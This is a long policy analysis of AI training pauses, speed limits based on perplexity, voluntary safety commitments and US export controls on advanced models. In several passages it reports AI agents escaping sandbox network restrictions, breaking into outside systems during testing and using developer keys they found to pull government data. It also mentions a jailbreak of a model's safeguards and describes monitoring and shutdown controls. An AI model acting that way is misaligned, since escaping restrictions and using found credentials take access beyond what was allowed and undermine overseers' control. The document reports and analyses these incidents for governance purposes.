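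Mosk's data show when vendors issue patches but not when users install them, so they leave out the period in between, when a published fix can help an attacker most. There are signs that attackers are using this period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. This does not contradict Mosk's flat count, because that count covers only 13 firms and only flaws published by May.

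Some attacks don't require an undiscovered flaw. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during tests. It said the models had not used complex vulnerabilities, so a better search for subtle bugs would probably not have prevented the breaches.

In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Coker (2026) reports similar advice from Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec. O'Brien thinks the time available for patching is shrinking so fast that organisations should assume attackers will exploit their software, and prepare to limit the damage.

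## What a pause changes when others continue

Models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, so pausing the development of stronger models might help. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. But one company's pause does not stop the others, and what that company gains and loses depends on exactly what it pauses and whether its rivals can advance without it.

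### Three kinds of pause

People use "pause" to mean three things. A developer can delay a release while it continues training, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It can stop training, which delays the capability itself. Or it can agree with its rivals that all of them will stop training. Companies increasingly prefer the word "pacing", which the think tank IFP considers vague enough to cover many policies.

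Stopping training can shorten defenders' head start over attackers, even when delaying public release would not. Suppose a developer could finish a much better hacking model in January and give it to defenders at once, while an open-weight developer will publish an equally good one in June. If the first developer delays only the public release, defenders keep their five-month head start. If it instead stops training for two months, defenders get the model in March, attackers still get theirs in June, and the head start shrinks to three months. According to OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, calls this period the "defenders window".

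Stopping training guards against a different danger, that a model does harm before its release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so delaying their release would not have prevented the attack.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped training or is only holding back its results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

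### The arithmetic of stopping alone

Suppose a leading developer is five months ahead of an open-weight developer that works independently and improves at the same speed. If the leader pauses for two weeks, its lead falls to four and a half months. A six-month pause puts the follower a month ahead.

If the follower learns only by distilling the leader's released models, the leader's pause delays both. The follower spends the first five months copying what the leader has already released, and then has nothing left to copy. Once the leader resumes, the follower is five months behind each new model, as before.

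Many followers probably do some of each. If a follower continues at a fraction *s* of its normal speed while the leader pauses for *P* months, a lead of *L* months shrinks to *L* − *sP* months. The table shows how many months after the leader's next advance the follower would match it.

| Length of the leader's stop | Independent follower | Follower slowed to half speed | Follower that only distils |
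|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 months | −1 (follower ahead) | 2 | 5 |

The evidence from Z.ai and Moonshot suggests that followers develop hacking ability largely on their own. Distillation may speed up both companies, but a leader that stopped training for six months could not count on keeping its lead. If a follower relied only on distilling the leader's models, delaying their release would slow it as much as stopping training would.

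A real pause may also delay the leading developer by less time than the pause lasts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, which would let them advance faster once the limit rose.

A leader's nearest rival is often another closed developer that is much less than five months behind. If that rival is one month behind, a two-week pause halves the lead and a six-week pause eliminates it.

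### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first reported pause of the summer was small. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, says the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model was failing in ways that tests had not caught. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a larger stop. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on research machines where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.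 Besides the break-in, it cited rapid progress in its own research and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber rating.

OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs more strictly and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the job. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

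Reinforcement learning resumed after the two weeks, but on 18 August OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and so were many jobs involving Astra. The company was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI's second pause in training ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research agent got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its latest models, testing them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API continued to operate. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. That run already penalised such behaviour, so OpenAI planned a new one with further measures to keep the model to its task.

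OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. Condon reports that in one case the agents found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data, all of it public. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

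The September escape partly tested what the August pause had achieved. The monitoring worked quickly, and OpenAI judged the incident less serious than earlier ones. But the stricter isolation still had a gap. OpenAI has since cut training off from the internet completely and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

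A company can fix many of its own security problems in two weeks if it knows what they are. Such a short pause does much less for everyone else's software. At the rate Anthropic recorded from May to November, two weeks would bring fewer than 50 patches for the thousands of open-source flaws that still need them.

OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot easily check this, and the pause may have had some offsetting benefit. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI could have used any capacity freed by the pause to serve existing customers.

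### Whether one company should stop alone

No rival appears to have followed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its first training pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. 北京商报 says, without giving a source, that Anthropic did pause non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work in response to incidents with its own models.

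This record supports the common argument that a careful company would only lose influence by stopping alone. Customers and researchers would go to less careful rivals, and officials would have less reason to listen to a company that no longer built the best models. If it stayed at the frontier, it could press for a general slowdown and take part in one. It could also make such a dramatic gesture only once, so it should wait until others are likely to join.

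One argument for pausing anyway is that a sacrifice can persuade people who ignore warnings. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview helped draw the Trump administration into what Axios calls "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". If a leading company stopped for three months, let outsiders verify the pause and invited its rivals to do the same, governments and the public might pressure those rivals. And if nobody knows how to control a much stronger model, having the most careful company build it first may not help much.

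Mythos Preview may be a poor precedent because it posed a specific danger that officials could understand and software companies could reduce. A company that paused over a more general fear, then resumed having achieved little, might appear to have wanted publicity.

The argument from influence is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI paused training twice and was still among the leaders in November, so it evidently did not lose its place by stopping for a couple of weeks. Pausing may also have helped it keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Nobody has tried a three-month pause, so we can only guess how one would affect rivals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues against fixing the length of a pause in advance and thinks companies should take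 as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

### Proposals to slow down together

Companies that would lose too much by pausing alone could agree to pause together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

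The July petition by AI company employees asked for less than a pause. The Decoder explains that the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and said the tools to coordinate this did not yet exist. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build those tools.

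By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff that month. The companies had no agreed way to decide when to slow down.

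### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product, 1/64, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here about 1.39, which they call the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

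Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from its skill at predicting text, which it learns in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Companies could therefore adopt common limits based on loss (a measure of prediction error) and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and Brockman developed the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen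 to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also describes three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises:

- **It misses later training.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
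- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained as capable.
- **It could encourage riskier methods.** Companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

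The first drawback is especially serious for hacking ability. A limit on loss could not have distinguished GLM-5.3 from the much less dangerous GLM-5.2, because they share a base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

Mowshowitz also points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. A common test could measure uncertainty per character instead of per token, but some models would still have seen more text like the test than others.

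Perplexity still has an advantage over training compute, a common alternative measure. A researcher at the evaluator METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. A compute limit set at that level would not have covered them.

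Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a pause is meant to address, but companies would have to agree on how to measure them.

### Checking that others have stopped

Each company would also need to know that its rivals were keeping to the agreement. A company that secretly trained for two months of a joint six-month pause would gain a two-month lead over rivals that had been level with it.

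Inspectors could look for large training runs in data centres, but the runs may not stand out. If a modern chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips can complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Reinforcement learning is even harder to spot because it consists largely of a model producing answers, much as it does when serving customers. An inspector would probably need to see a company's internal records as well as its electricity use.

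Loss is no easier to check from outside, since the company has to supply the figures or let someone test the unfinished model. If Kaplan is right that companies can worsen their loss without giving up much, an inspector could record every figure correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Evaluators who work inside a company for months, as METR's have at Anthropic, would have a better chance of noticing that the company had done this.

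### Competition law

Even if the leading developers trusted each other completely, an agreement to pause could raise antitrust problems. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly strict about competitors who agree to limit output. An agreement to withhold better models would leave customers with less choice and could look like a cartel.

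A concern for safety may not excuse an agreement between competitors to pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. European competition law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

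The antitrust risk depends largely on the form of the agreement. A shared monitoring standard that each company could meet at its own speed resembles the safety standards that many industries write lawfully. An agreement that nobody will train a better model before a set date is closer to a limit on output. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would have companies apply the measure individually. That should be safer than a contract, although courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department for its view in advance, or ask Congress for an exemption. A law requiring them to stop would largely remove the problem.

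### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading developers would remove the risk that they overtake one another, but not the risk from developers who never joined. In the earlier illustration, if every leading American company stopped for six months, the independent open-weight developer would still finish a month ahead of them.

Slowing down would use up the lead more gradually than pausing. If the leaders worked at half speed, a five-month lead would last ten months. At 80% of full speed, it would last 25 months. The leaders could use that time to improve their safeguards, but would eventually have to bring the follower into the agreement or speed up again.

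The most important outsiders are Chinese developers, and their government has shown some interest in cooperation. Condon reports that in September Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Soon afterwards, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot". But a country with a large lead could also pause briefly and stay ahead. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a sixth of a five-month lead.

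## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Since 2023, AI companies have made public safety promises to governments, and they have mostly kept the ones that required little of them. They have kept promises to stop training or withhold a model less reliably, and Anthropic withdrew the strictest of these before it had required the company to stop.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and pay outsiders who report flaws. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

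In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that stay close to the original wording. For each company, they looked for documents published by the end of 2024 that showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

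The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Results varied widely between promises, as the table shows.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
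| Test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company told the public what its models could do, which it already had a commercial reason to do. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. This commitment matters a great deal for staged release because a thief who copies the weights avoids all the vetting and monitoring.

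A company could score zero without having broken its word. Companies had not promised to publish all of this information, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images.

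The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House wanted. They blame much of the uncertainty on the scheme's design, which made nobody responsible for monitoring the companies or telling the public what the companies had done.

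### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable and how it would respond to them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the limits it had set, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Twenty companies signed, and their frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Late that year, eight had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, one of which, Zhipu (now Z.ai), released GLM-5.3 the following summer.

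*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the other twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard was high, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

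The grades cover what companies wrote, not what they did, but the wording shows why the Seoul promise is hard to enforce. Most companies said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and left unclear who could make or veto the decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company sets a vague limit and judges for itself whether it has crossed it, outsiders can hardly show that it broke its promise.

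### Promises to stop or withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own policies before the Seoul summit. The table shows how their promises changed and what each company said it would do if a rival were less careful.

| Policy | When the company would stop or withhold | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever the required safeguards are not ready | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
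| Anthropic, October 2024 | Not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Might lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards and it does not | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release a model only if the risk left after safeguards is medium or lower; develop it further only if that risk is high or lower | No provision |
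| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model rated High once safeguards are sufficient; halt development of one rated Critical until it has specified safeguards for that level | Might relax its requirements, on four conditions |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on safety levels, loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. A model was meant to fail the tests while it was still a sixfold increase short of being dangerous, so one that narrowly passed would still be in the safe range at the next test. If a model failed and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training.

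*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the company ruled out using the danger of other companies' models to excuse the danger of its own. It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

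Anthropic then weakened the policy in steps. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced fixed tests with broader judgements about a model's abilities and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. That May, about a week before it first released a model under its next security standard, it decided that the standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason was that the main danger came from many people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing it.

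In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. An executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the usual argument against stopping alone, that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

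The new promises to delay apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or are about to double the pace of AI progress. They also require strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

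Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, the 2023 policy included a procedure for amending it, and the company published its changes and reasons, which is more honest than quietly ignoring a rule. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when competition makes it hard to keep.

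Anthropic has replaced some of its commitments to act with commitments to disclose more information. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. If its main justification for going ahead is the danger that other developers' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important details.

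Anthropic has sometimes done more than it promised. None of the four capability thresholds in its July policy concerns hacking, and the policy's record of changes since February mentions no such threshold. Yet Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause. Its 2023 policy had already included the idea of giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, with cancer research as the example.

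#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk that remained after safeguards, which could include restricting a model to trusted users. OpenAI said pausing might be necessary, but only as a last resort. The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, which the board could reverse. OpenAI (2025) still cited the "medium or below" rule in a February report on its voluntary commitments, about two months before replacing the rule.

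Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the ratings describe what a model can do, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. This gives the company more discretion over releases, but it also made at least one threshold stricter. In 2023, a model was rated Critical for cyber risk if it could build working zero-day exploits for all software projects, while in 2025 it only had to do so for many well-protected critical systems.

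Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause on rivals. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions would make it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, but they would not stop a gradual decline in which each company stays slightly more careful than a rival whose standards are falling. Stelling and colleagues give a similar warning.

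*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new framework was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI said little about how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had also not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need.

That omission became urgent in the summer of 2026, when Astra approached the Critical cyber rating. OpenAI paused some of its training, as its framework would suggest, and later released Astra without its strongest cyber functions. It was also changing the rules as they began to matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a new framework was on the way. The new framework may not be weaker, since OpenAI had to specify the missing safeguards somewhere. But according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that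 the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied.

OpenAI has since proposed a stronger rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

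### What the promises achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI acted quickly, both publishing detailed safety policies within five months of the first White House commitments. Other companies then copied the idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the Seoul commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

Lawmakers later modeled legal requirements on companies' voluntary safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, and the European Union's code of practice for AI also requires one. By May 2026, OpenAI had published a document explaining how its practices met both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). The voluntary frameworks also made it harder for companies to argue that writing one was impractical.

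Outside testing also began by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with the government, had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute, since renamed CAISI, later produced some of the best public evidence on how Mythos Preview compared with its rivals.

### Two research pauses

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work by agreement. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or genes from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each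 experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines the following year.

There is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a scientist who cheated could not have published the results without being found out. The pause also lasted only about seven months. Most of the researchers depended on public money, so funders could enforce the later guidelines by withdrawing grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients abroad without approval in 1980, he lost federal grants. But the guidelines did not bind companies that used only private money, and the first biotechnology firms were starting up at the time.

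The second case began in 2011, when laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause lasted a year, until several countries had settled their rules, and researchers with US funding waited a little longer. It delayed new experiments but not the release of the existing results, which both laboratories published in 2012.

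It also left the main dispute unresolved. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects and asked privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily. The funding pause lasted just over three years, until the government introduced a special review for such work. The government could maintain the pause long after researchers might have wanted to resume, but only for work it funded.

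### Responsible Care and the nuclear inspectors

Industries have found lasting restraint harder. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 by requiring its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that US law required factories to report. Members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. A member benefited from the industry's better reputation whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants. At the time, the association neither required outside inspections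 nor expelled members who ignored the program's codes.

The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants owned by other companies. This may be because an explosion can destroy a company's own factory, while most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI companies may likewise protect their own systems more reliably than they reduce risks to everyone else's.

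American nuclear power companies built a stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects each plant and shares the results with the chief executives of the other companies. Its ratings can affect a plant's insurance premiums, and it is backed by a federal regulator that can close plants. In 1988, after the regulator had shut the badly run Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised the owner's management to its board, and the top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the decade, though tighter federal rules were partly responsible.

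### When restraint lasts

These cases suggest that restraint lasts when few people need to be persuaded, each can see what the others do, they give up little by holding back, and someone can punish violations. The nuclear example suggests that a credible threat of punishment can sustain restraint even when the parties give up a lot. The last two rows of the table apply the same criteria to AI.

| Case | Who had to agree | Could others see a breach? | Cost of restraint | Possible punishment | Result |
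|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few laboratories | Yes, on publication | Months of delay | Loss of public funds | Held |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 | A few laboratories | Mostly | A year's delay | Loss of public funds | Held |
| Responsible Care, early years | Well over 100 companies | Emissions, yes; management, no | Continuing expense | Expulsion, not used | No faster fall in pollution |
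| US nuclear plants, since 1979 | Dozens of companies | Yes, through inspections | Continuing expense | Higher premiums, closure | Largely held |
| Restricting cyber models | A few closed developers, plus those that publish weights | Mostly | Fairly low | Weak | Held by the leading closed developers in 2026 |
| Pausing AI training | The same developers | Not reliably | Potentially high | Weak | OpenAI paused alone, briefly |

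Only a few companies build the strongest models, so agreement among them is possible. More parties would have to agree if developers that publish weights were included. The Asilomar scientists did not have to worry that one laboratory would give hobbyists the means to repeat its experiments.

Outsiders can check some commitments more easily than others. Customers notice quickly when a developer releases a model or removes its safeguards, and researchers can test the public version. Training runs and the security of model weights are harder to check, and companies' promises in these areas have also been weak or badly documented.

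A developer gives up much less by restricting a cyber model than by stopping training. This helps explain how Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February and restrict Mythos Preview in April without acting inconsistently.

Punishment is the weakest condition. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers, staff or public trust, but Anthropic remained a leading developer after abandoning its best-known promise. The companies that signed the accord of September 2026 still largely police themselves. AI developers have no equivalent of the NIH, which could withdraw funding, or of a nuclear insurer, which can raise a careless member's premium.

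The researchers in both scientific pauses could also expect them to end, since they were waiting for precautions or rules that public bodies could adopt within about a year. Anthropic now makes a similar point about its own policy. It thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers had to show that their models were safe, and whether they had done so.

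## What governments have required, and what law can reach

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government overruled that decision, when the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the restricted version for vetted defenders. Most of the government's other requests to AI developers this year have been voluntary. California and the European Union have binding rules, but these mainly require companies to assess their models and report what goes wrong.

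### The June export order

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not identify and block all of them at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

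The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the letter contained no details of the danger, but officials explained that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one specific instance and would draw similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such control.

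Anthropic's objection has some force. The company does not think anyone can prevent every jailbreak, and a government that recalled every model with a known jailbreak would soon have recalled them all. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using an ability that Anthropic had itself called too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said Anthropic's own branding had made the legal case against it.

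Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

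The law firm finds both uses novel. Export law covers technology needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies also does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

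The order also took a tool away from defenders. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the organisations that Anthropic had vetted lost access to Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. On 26 June a second letter restored access for certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else waited until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

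Meanwhile, anyone could download GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model that Z.ai had just released, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect it. Girnus made a related point about the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and largely failed.

### Voluntary testing that works like a licence

On his first day back in office, President Trump scrapped an earlier order that made companies share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order, he signed a much gentler executive order, which set up a process for developers to share their most advanced cyber models voluntarily, Newsday reported. A national security memorandum followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents as a turn to a more "custodial stance".

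Officials spent two months working out the details and presented them to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies accepted the new framework, which lets the government review frontier models, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models it covers or what counts as failing. It reportedly allows up to 30 days of testing before release and at first left out open-weight models, though later reports said officials would add them.

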